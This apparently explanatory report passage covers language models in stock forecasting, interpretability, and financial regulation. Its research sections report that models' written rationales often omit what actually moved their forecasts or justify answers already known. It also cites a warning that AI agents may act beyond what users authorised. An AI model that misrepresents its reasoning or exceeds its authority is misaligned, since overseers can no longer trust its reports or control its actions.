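For share prices, the researchers used a different procedure, similar to Kelly and colleagues'. Each year they fitted a regression to the features of Reuters alerts from the preceding four years and built a long-short portfolio from its forecasts. The ten features with the largest weights concerned commodities, derivatives, bonds, unemployment, GDP, financial distress and revenue growth. Company-specific topics dominated only when the list grew to about a thousand features, presumably because each one applies to fewer firms. The size of a weight is a fair guide to importance only if the features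 vary by similar amounts.

| Input to the regression | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 labelled features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues conclude that a readable input can beat an opaque one. The last row supports this conclusion. The rows for 10 and 50 features are weaker evidence because the researchers ranked the features once, using regressions over the whole period. The choice of features for the early years therefore used later data. The portfolio results also leave out trading costs, which took most or all of the profit from similar strategies in Chun He's tests.

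The accuracy column is less impressive than it seems. In the test years, about 48.6% of the alerts came before a rise during the next trading session, so always predicting "down" would have been right about 51.4% of the time. If the features are useful, it is for ranking stocks against one another.

### Turning a concept up or down

Because the decoder records what each feature adds to the model's internal state, researchers can add more of it, or take some away, and let the model carry on:

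new state = old state + α × the feature's direction

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues steered a feature for positive sentiment while Gemma rated 2.1 million Reuters alerts as good or bad for a share price. Without steering, Gemma rated 67.6% of the alerts as good. At the strongest negative setting, that proportion fell to 58.4%, and the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio built on the ratings rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Instructing Gemma in the prompt to be less optimistic worked far worse. It rated almost every alert as bad, and the Sharpe ratio fell sharply.

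This matters to a risk officer because people usually make a chatbot cautious by telling it to be cautious. In another test, Gemma had to choose between two equally risky projects with net present values of $12 million and $7 million. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, and Gemma kept choosing the better project when the researchers raised a feature for caution. When they instead told it in the prompt to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually switched to the worse one. The instruction had also weakened the features for capital budgeting, which the question was about. The comparison slightly favors raising a feature, because that method is designed to leave the other features in the same layer unchanged, though features in later layers may still change.

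Steering also corrected an error about the 2008 financial crisis. Gemma had forecast that the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills would rise, with the explanation that frightened investors would buy the bills and push up their rates. Buying pushes up the price and so lowers the rate. When the researchers turned up a feature for quantitative easing (bond purchases by a central bank), Gemma forecast a fall and mentioned that central banks cut rates in a crisis. But the researchers already knew that rates had fallen when they chose the feature, whereas an investor in 2008 would have had to guess which one to raise. The new explanation was about rate cuts even though the feature was named after bond purchases, which suggests that the labels are only approximate.

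### What the scan leaves out

The shares of influence, such as the 61% for corporate finance, cover only the labelled features, leaving out the other 94% of features and anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If a forecast depended on Gemma's memory of what happened to a company, the chart would still divide the influence among economic topics. The influence formula is also an approximation that works for small changes, so it can mislead when concepts interact, as the lawsuit and the guidance did.

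The paper's coloured maps show different regions lighting up for different questions. The program that drew the maps used the topic labels to place the features, so the neat regions are not independent evidence that the model organises its knowledge that way.

The method also needs access to a model's internal activity and an autoencoder trained for that model, and a fund that rents a commercial chatbot has neither. Other papers that apply the technique to finance, using open models, include *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which uses features from earnings calls to predict earnings surprises, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which covers trading, sentiment and bias.

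### Training a model to justify its forecasts

Most users will settle for asking the model to explain its predictions. *Learning to Generate Explainable Stock Predictions using Self-Reflective Large Language Models* (Koa, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to do this. Paying experts to write an explanation for every price move would cost too much, so the system generates its own training examples.

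One language model condenses five days of tweets about a stock into a list of facts. A second model predicts whether the price will rise or fall the next day and explains why. If the prediction is wrong, the second model receives that feedback, writes a critique of its own reasoning, and tries again. Each success after a failure yields a pair of answers, one right and one wrong. Another model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the final model is trained to produce answers that score highly.

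The reward depends only on whether the predicted direction was right. Because there are only two directions, a model that learns it was wrong also learns the answer, and its next explanation justifies a result it already knows. The final model was right 51.4% of the time on the largest stock in each of 11 industries, and excluding days without useful tweets raised this to 54.4%.

Koa and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade the explanations from 1 to 7. Their model got 6.4 for clarity and 6.0 for consistency with the facts. GPT-3.5 got 6.3 and 5.6, although its predictions had been right only 21% of the time, largely because it kept answering "mixed". They acknowledge that the models wrote good explanations even for wrong predictions, so an investor can't use the quality of the explanation to judge the forecast.

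Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, went further in working backwards from the answer. The best commercial models output their conclusions but not their full reasoning, so the researchers had other models reconstruct plausible reasoning and trained on that. The training examples support the rating, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", that later price movements justified. However, one training stage rewards the model for backing each claim with a quotation and its source. Readers can therefore check the claims, even if they aren't why the model chose the rating.

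### Do the reasons match what moved the decision?

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its decision by changing the evidence and checking whether both change. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained to forecast world events from news articles, removing a single article in each of 1,303 tests. In 460 tests, the forecast probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs of the same prompt.

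Some of these cases may be harmless, because the remaining articles could support the same argument less strongly, and an average over three runs is still noisy. By contrast, when the researchers inserted a false article, the model adopted it and openly cited it on 81% of questions, and used it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A manager who read the reasoning and checked the source would usually see what had misled the model.

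A larger version of the model seemed to settle on most answers before it started to reason. It gave its usual answer on 67% of questions when made to answer immediately, and reasoning first raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate whether a forecast was right. When the evidence changed, the classifier's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the cases where the reasoning didn't mention the change. The questions were about general news rather than share prices, and Goodfire, one of the two companies behind the study, builds tools for examining models.

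A test with shares gave a similar result. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them. One model recommended buying more of PetroChina, calling it a "defensive blue-chip with strong downside protection". When the researchers hid the company's code and left the numbers unchanged, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials. Its stated reason sounded like a conclusion from the data but came from what it remembered about the company. The reason was arguably honest, but a reader could spot its source only by knowing that the data contained no description of the company. The agents in Wang's benchmark also often cited news for their trades, yet removing the news hardly changed their returns.

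Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested models on risky choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to those of a perfectly rational agent, while asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them away again. So an auditor who replays a trade and adds "explain why" may be examining a different decision from the one that produced the trade.

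*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that, for LLMs in general, a plausible rationale shows only an ability to write rationales. It notes that people also give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly altered. A fund manager's account of a trade may therefore be no more faithful than a model's. But a reader can check the claims in a written rationale. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring errors in models' stock recommendations, and it warns about errors such as old information, misread ratios and wrong sums. Any of these is a good reason to reject a recommendation, whatever process produced it.

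### Simple models, or safeguards around opaque ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can follow instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also denied that simple models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful variables.

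Financial text is a hard case for her argument, because words have to be converted into variables first. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Chun He's table of average returns, which any reader can check, did better than a regression on embeddings. But in Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev's work on company accounts, where the inputs were already meaningful ratios, a neural network clearly beat logistic regression.

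Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow opaque models under certain conditions, arguing that a ban would stop banks and insurers from using better tools to manage risk. A firm should first show how much better the complex model performs than a simpler one in a range of situations. If it is clearly and significantly better, and the gap in explanation is limited, supervisors could accept safeguards in place of a full explanation. These include frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable, monitoring, human oversight, automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions, and readiness to switch the model off quickly. For calculating the capital a bank must hold, they would restrict such models to certain uses or set a stricter minimum.

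They write mainly about banks and insurers, and they don't speak for the BIS. Existing rules vary. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that firms must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Taken literally, this would rule out practically every commercial chatbot. Japan's regulator accepts checks based on the best information available. The BIS has also begun work with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority on prototype explanation tools, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025). "Two Sigma's altered models and the rules on model-driven investing" covers what the law already requires of firms that invest with models.

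Safeguards suit trading signals better than loans, because a fund can see from prices within days whether a forecast was right, while a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Monitoring detects failure sooner in strong signals than in weak ones, because a Sharpe ratio measured over a short period is imprecise. If a signal with a ratio of 3 stops working, its results will fall two standard errors short of expectations after about five months, compared with four years for a signal with a ratio of 1. The fund may lose a good deal of money in the meantime. With an explanation showing that the model was reacting to a company's name, the manager could have spotted the problem on the first day.

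## Two Sigma's altered models and the rules on model-driven investing

For almost two years, some models at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that managed about $60 billion, traded in versions the firm had not examined. Firms that test or explain a model take for granted that the version they examined is the one that trades. In January 2025, Two Sigma settled charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had neglected a known weakness in its models. In September, prosecutors charged the researcher who had allegedly exploited it. The models were statistical forecasting programs, not language models, but any trading signal raises the same questions of who controls it and who is responsible when clients lose money.

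### How fourteen models came to copy others

Two Sigma's researchers, called modellers, build computer models that forecast the returns of securities, and the firm combines many forecasts to decide what to buy and sell for clients. It approved each model before live trading, but it kept some of the models' settings, or parameters, in a database where many employees could change them without approval.

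One parameter governed how far a model's forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's existing models, which the firm called decorrelation. A simplified version looks like this:

forecast passed on = model's own forecast − d × existing models' forecast

Suppose the existing models forecast −2% for the pump maker and a new one forecasts −2.2%, mostly for the same reasons. With d at 1, the new model adds only the −0.2% difference, and the combined forecast is −2.2%. If someone sets d to 0, the new model adds its full −2.2%, and the combined forecast becomes −4.2%. The fund then sells nearly twice as many shares on almost the same information. The new model also looks excellent, because it repeats forecasts that have already proved good.

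In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a modeller at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least fourteen models so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts, while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique. Two Sigma then traded for clients in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, 2025). The firm rewarded him with about $23 million in year-end pay, and he spent part of it on an apartment in Manhattan. When the firm uncovered the changes, he allegedly altered the parameters again to hide what he had done.

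| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By March 2019 | Two Sigma staff recognise the weakness in the models |
| November 2021 | Start of the alleged changes |
| August 2023 | End of the alleged changes; the firm begins to fix the weakness |
| 2024 | Two Sigma fires Wu |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma settles with the SEC |
| September 2025 | Prosecutors and the SEC charge Wu |

Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In a separate civil suit, the SEC is seeking repayment, a penalty and a ban from working with investment advisers. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges. No arrest, plea or judgment seems to have been reported since, and no court has tested the allegations.

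The charge is unusual because criminal cases against quantitative researchers have more often concerned stolen code, as in the January 2025 indictment of Richard Ho, a former trader at Headlands Technologies. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) cites both cases as a sign that prosecutors are looking more closely at individual researchers.

### What the SEC held the firm responsible for

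The SEC estimated that the changes cost some funds and client accounts about $165 million and earned others over $400 million more than they would have made otherwise. Two Sigma's clients as a group were therefore probably better off, but this was no defence, because an adviser owes its duty to each client separately and the clients who lost had not agreed to subsidise the others. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the investigation.

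It also paid a penalty of $90 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Investment Executive reported. The SEC held the firm responsible for several things:

- It breached its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in clients' best interests, by leaving a known weakness open. For this charge the SEC needed to show only negligence, not an intention to deceive.
- It lacked adequate written procedures to deal with the weakness. American advisers must have such procedures, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.
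- One of its two companies, Two Sigma Investments, failed to supervise the employee who made the changes.
- It required departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency, which broke a rule protecting whistleblowers.

The first two findings concern the firm's failure to act, which the SEC dated from March 2019 to October 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for January 2025* (2025). The firm therefore had about two years and eight months to restrict access before Wu's alleged changes. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of enforcement at the SEC.

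The SEC did not fault the models for forecasting badly. Nor did it accuse the firm of joining in the alleged fraud.

### Opaque models or weak controls?

Weak controls explain most of the delay in finding the changes. A nightly program that compared each live parameter with its approved value would have caught the first change within a day, even if whoever ran it did not know what the parameter did. The firm could also have calculated how closely the forecasts of different models agreed, without examining how the models worked. That should have revealed that the forecasts of fourteen supposedly original models moved with those of older ones.

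The system's complexity may still have made the changes harder to notice in the trades. When a firm combines many forecasts, a position that is too large can have many innocent causes. Watching results would not have helped much either, because fund managers look hardest at models that lose money, and models that copied successful ones would have made money. The safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept in place of a full explanation therefore work only if the firm also controls who can change the model.

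Firms that use language models have more settings to guard. The prompt works much like a parameter, since Wang found that one added rule can sharply change how much an agent invests. An outside developer may also replace the model while keeping the same product name. To detect such changes, a fund has to record the exact model version and prompt used for every order, and rerun a fixed set of test announcements to see whether the answers have changed.

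### When the signal comes from another firm

Suppose the fund that owns the pump maker's shares had bought its forecast from a data company. The company's model misread a routine announcement, the fund sold 20,000 shares, and the price rose 10% the next day. The clients would turn first to the fund's adviser, because it promised to manage their money and chose the supplier.

American regulators take the same view, as a case against F-Squared Investments, a Massachusetts firm, shows. F-Squared sold other advisers a signal called AlphaSector, which indicated when to hold or sell funds that track industries such as energy and health care. It advertised a backtest going back to 2001 as a real record. The backtest had also applied each signal a week too early, a look-ahead bias that inflated the results by about 350%. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing in 2014 and paid $35 million. Virtus, a fund company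 that had used the signal and repeated the claims, paid $16.5 million the following year. In 2016 the SEC also fined 13 smaller advisers between $100,000 and $500,000 each for passing on the figures without evidence to support them, even though they had believed F-Squared.

The supplier's position is safer if it has told the truth. American law has an exemption for publishers, so a company that sends the same signal to all its subscribers usually does not count as an investment adviser and owes their clients no fiduciary duty. In 2022 the SEC asked for comments on whether providers of indices and model portfolios should count as advisers, but no rule followed. The adviser can sue the supplier for breach of contract, but commercial licences commonly limit such claims to one year's fees. If the forecasts cost €60,000 a year and the fund loses €500,000, the adviser may recover only €60,000.

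European law gives investors little more recourse against the supplier. A new EU directive makes software companies liable for defective products sold from 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not losses from bad trades.

Clients may also find it hard to recover money from an American adviser. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Investment Advisers Act allows clients to cancel the contract and get their fees back, but not to claim damages for losses. They can sue under state law, but the contract may limit the adviser's liability. A wrong forecast isn't evidence of negligence in itself, since even a good signal is wrong almost half the time. Clients would have to show that the adviser failed to check the supplier, ignored warnings or misdescribed what it was doing.

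In 2022 the SEC proposed to spell out what such checks should include. Advisers would have had to assess a supplier's competence and risks before hiring it, and monitor it afterwards. According to InvestmentNews' *Divided SEC proposes new requirements for investment adviser outsourcing*, the proposal covered services such as advice models, custom indices and trading software. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes New Rule to Require Investment Advisers to Conduct Additional Oversight* (2022) explains that advisers would also have had to keep records of their checks for five years after the contract ended. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025). Advisers still have their general duty, but American law has no detailed list of what they must check.

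The people who build or approve a model can be liable too. In 2018 four Transamerica companies agreed to pay about $97 million over funds and strategies they had sold as run by quantitative models. The four included the company that ran the models and those that sold the products. A junior analyst with little experience had built the models, which contained many errors. When the managers learned of the errors, they stopped using the models without telling investors. The SEC also fined two former executives $65,000 and $25,000 but did not charge the analyst.

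### Testing, monitoring and a kill function in the EU

The EU has more specific rules for programs that trade. Its main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, and at what price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. This definition covers a model that sends the sell order for the pump maker's shares, but not one that only gives a forecast to a manager.

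Firms covered by the rules must test a program before using it and after any substantial update, in a system separate from live trading. A person chosen by senior management must approve its use. At first the firm must limit how many securities the program can trade and how much it can buy or sell. Later the firm must carry out a yearly review, including a stress test at twice the highest message traffic of the past six months. Staff must monitor orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Automatic limits must block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market.

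The firm must also have a kill function to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once. This stops further damage but doesn't undo completed trades. If the fund had already sold half its shares in the pump maker when a manager noticed the mistake, it would have to buy them back at the new price.

The rules require a designated person to review any material change to the live trading system before the firm makes it. Two Sigma's modellers were able to skip that step. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for complying, and must have enough knowledge and documentation of the software to do so. Developers of large commercial language models rarely share much detail about their training, so it is unclear how a firm that lets such a model place orders could meet that requirement. The firm could probably document its own prompts, limits and tests.

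The rules apply only to investment firms, such as brokers and proprietary traders, and to other traders that are members of an exchange. Most fund managers are not members and send their orders through a broker, so the detailed requirements apply to the broker, which may know nothing about the model behind the order. Fund law separately requires managers to manage risk, and since January 2025 an EU law on digital resilience has held financial firms responsible for technology they rent. For important functions, their contracts must give them the right to inspect the supplier and a way to end the arrangement.

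Firms that use AI to advise individual clients must still make sure that each recommendation suits the client's knowledge, finances and tolerance for loss. EU rules state that automating the advice doesn't reduce this responsibility. ESMA repeated this for AI in a May 2024 statement and told firms' boards that they needed to understand how staff were using the technology. The suitability requirement protects a retired client, for example, from owning too many volatile shares, but it gives her no claim merely because a suitable share fell after a model recommended it.

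The United States has no general equivalent for advisers. It puts the controls on brokers, who since 2011 have had to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, broke this rule in August 2012, when technicians left old code on one of its eight servers. The code sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. A kill function would have prevented much of the loss if someone had known when to use it.

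### One named manager in the UK

British law kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit and also makes senior managers personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and asset managers since December 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve trading algorithms or material changes to them, or who monitor the algorithms, are fit for the job.

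At Two Sigma, this would have made it easier to identify who should have acted on the 2019 warning. The SEC's settlement with the firm named no manager as responsible for the delay.

Regulators have rarely used these powers in cases about technology, but one precedent concerns an outside supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. It found that he had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough checks of his own. A manager who accepted a model supplier's backtest in the same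 way could face a similar case.

A trading error at Citigroup shows why the limits on a program must be strict. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. He had been able to dismiss a pop-up with hundreds of warnings. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

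It is still unclear what counts as reasonable steps for an opaque model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of the year on how the regime applies to harm from AI, including how well managers must understand the systems they are responsible for. The FCA had said that its existing rules were enough. Guidance would help, because a manager who does not know what counts as sufficient care may avoid useful models or approve them without proper checks.

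### The SEC rule that never took effect

In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two to propose rules aimed specifically at predictive technology, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), as DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute* recounts. The SEC worried that a firm's software could steer a great many customers at once towards whatever earned the firm the most, such as frequent trading or the firm's own funds.

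Its main example came from Charles Schwab, the large American broker. Schwab advertised an automated advice service with no fee and described the portfolios as the product of disciplined analysis. The SEC alleged that Schwab had set the share of cash in advance so that an affiliate would earn enough money on it. Clients earned less because they held cash while markets were rising. In 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million.

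Under the proposal, a firm would have had to examine every use of a "covered technology" in its dealings with investors, and eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict of interest that put its own interests ahead of theirs. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* explains how far this would have departed from American rules on conflicts, which have traditionally relied on disclosure. Firms would also have had to document how each technology worked, review their procedures every year and keep records for inspectors.

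Covered technology meant any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC named neural networks and large language models, and gave a network that predicts stock returns as an example. The definition also included software licensed from others. Dealings with investors included managing their money, so a model that produced trading signals for a client's account would probably have been covered.

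Mark Uyeda (2023), one of the two commissioners who voted against, objected in *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest* that the definition covered nearly everything. The SEC had itself acknowledged that a spreadsheet with financial formulas could qualify, and Uyeda argued that a pocket calculator or even an abacus might. Firms would have had to document why a harmless tool was harmless, and some would have avoided useful tools. He also thought the rule unnecessary because the SEC had strengthened its conflict rules in 2019. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, made similar complaints about cost and innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

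The objection about breadth is convincing, because the SEC's own examples support it. The claim that the rule was unnecessary is weaker. The 2019 rule for brokers covers recommendations, but an app can use prompts and rankings to encourage trading, and these may not count as recommendations. Uyeda acknowledged that such a gap might exist and said that the SEC should have written a narrower rule to address it.

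The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. It wrote in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The withdrawal left the older duties in place. Two Sigma had settled five months earlier under laws that have no special provisions for AI.

The proposal would probably not have prevented the Two Sigma affair. It was meant to stop firms from using models that favoured them over their customers, whereas Wu allegedly deceived his own employer. It also would not have required forecasts to be accurate.

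### Why trading models are not on the EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight, logging and documented risk management, on systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the uses that qualify, and only two are in finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Models that pick shares, send orders or manage portfolios are not on the list.

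The omission follows from the list's purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A refused loan can affect where somebody lives, while a wrong forecast for the pump maker costs the fund's investors money, a loss that other laws already deal with. The European Commission can add uses to the list only by the same criteria, so a danger to market stability would not be enough by itself.

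Other parts of the Act still affect investment firms. A firm that offers clients a chatbot must make clear to them that they are dealing with a machine. Developers of general-purpose models must give businesses that build on those models certain information about what the models can and cannot do, which may help a firm meet its obligations under the trading rules. A broker's use of AI to decide how much an individual may borrow to buy shares might also be classed as high-risk, because that decision involves creditworthiness.

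### Firms that claimed to use AI

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first two settlements with investment advisers over false claims about AI. One of them, Toronto-based Delphia, had said that it used machine learning on its clients' own data, including their social media and spending, to choose investments, but it did not have that ability. When SEC examiners raised the matter in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used the data in this way, but it kept making such claims until 2023. It paid $225,000 to settle.

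Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm that had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert forecasts driven by AI, paid $175,000. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. In October 2024 the SEC also settled with Rimar Capital and two of the people behind it, who had raised almost $4 million with false claims about an AI trading platform. The two people paid a combined $310,000 in penalties.

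These cases were fairly easy to prove because an examiner could ask for the model and find that none existed. It is much harder to show that a firm with a real model has exaggerated how well it predicts prices. F-Squared's record was false because of a specific, traceable error. A firm that tried 50 prompts and advertised the best backtest could mislead investors almost as badly, even if every figure were correct. American rules let advisers advertise hypothetical results only to audiences likely to be able to judge them, and require advisers to explain the assumptions and risks.

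### Guidance in 2026 and India's rules for opaque algorithms

Since the SEC withdrew its proposal, American regulators have relied mainly on inspections. In their priorities for fiscal year 2026, the SEC's examiners said they would check whether firms described their use of AI accurately and had adequate procedures to supervise it. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, added a discussion of AI agents to its 2026 report, warning that agents might act beyond what their users had authorised and that their many steps could make a decision hard to trace.

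The Monetary Authority of Singapore has proposed AI guidelines for all the financial institutions it supervises, and took comments until the end of January 2026. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each system by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Systems with higher ratings would need stricter testing and oversight. A fund would presumably give a higher rating to a model that sends orders than to one that summarises annual reports for analysts.

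India has gone further on outside models. Since February 2025, a regulated firm that uses AI has been solely responsible for the output it relies on, whether it built the tool or bought it. Another set of rules from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), on algorithms offered to individual investors through brokers, has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. The broker is legally the principal and the algorithm's supplier its agent, so a customer can complain to the broker about either. Every order must carry an identifier linking it to the algorithm that produced it, and the exchange can stop all orders from one algorithm.

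SEBI also sets stricter rules for opaque algorithms. If users can see and repeat an algorithm's logic, the supplier needs only the ordinary approval. If they cannot, the supplier must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. When the logic changes, the supplier must register the algorithm again and write a new report. Users then have a professional who is answerable for the strategy, even if the users never learn how it works. The requirement suits a fixed trading formula better than a language model, because a developer may update a language model without telling the supplier. It is also not obvious whether a new model version or a reworded prompt counts as a change in logic.
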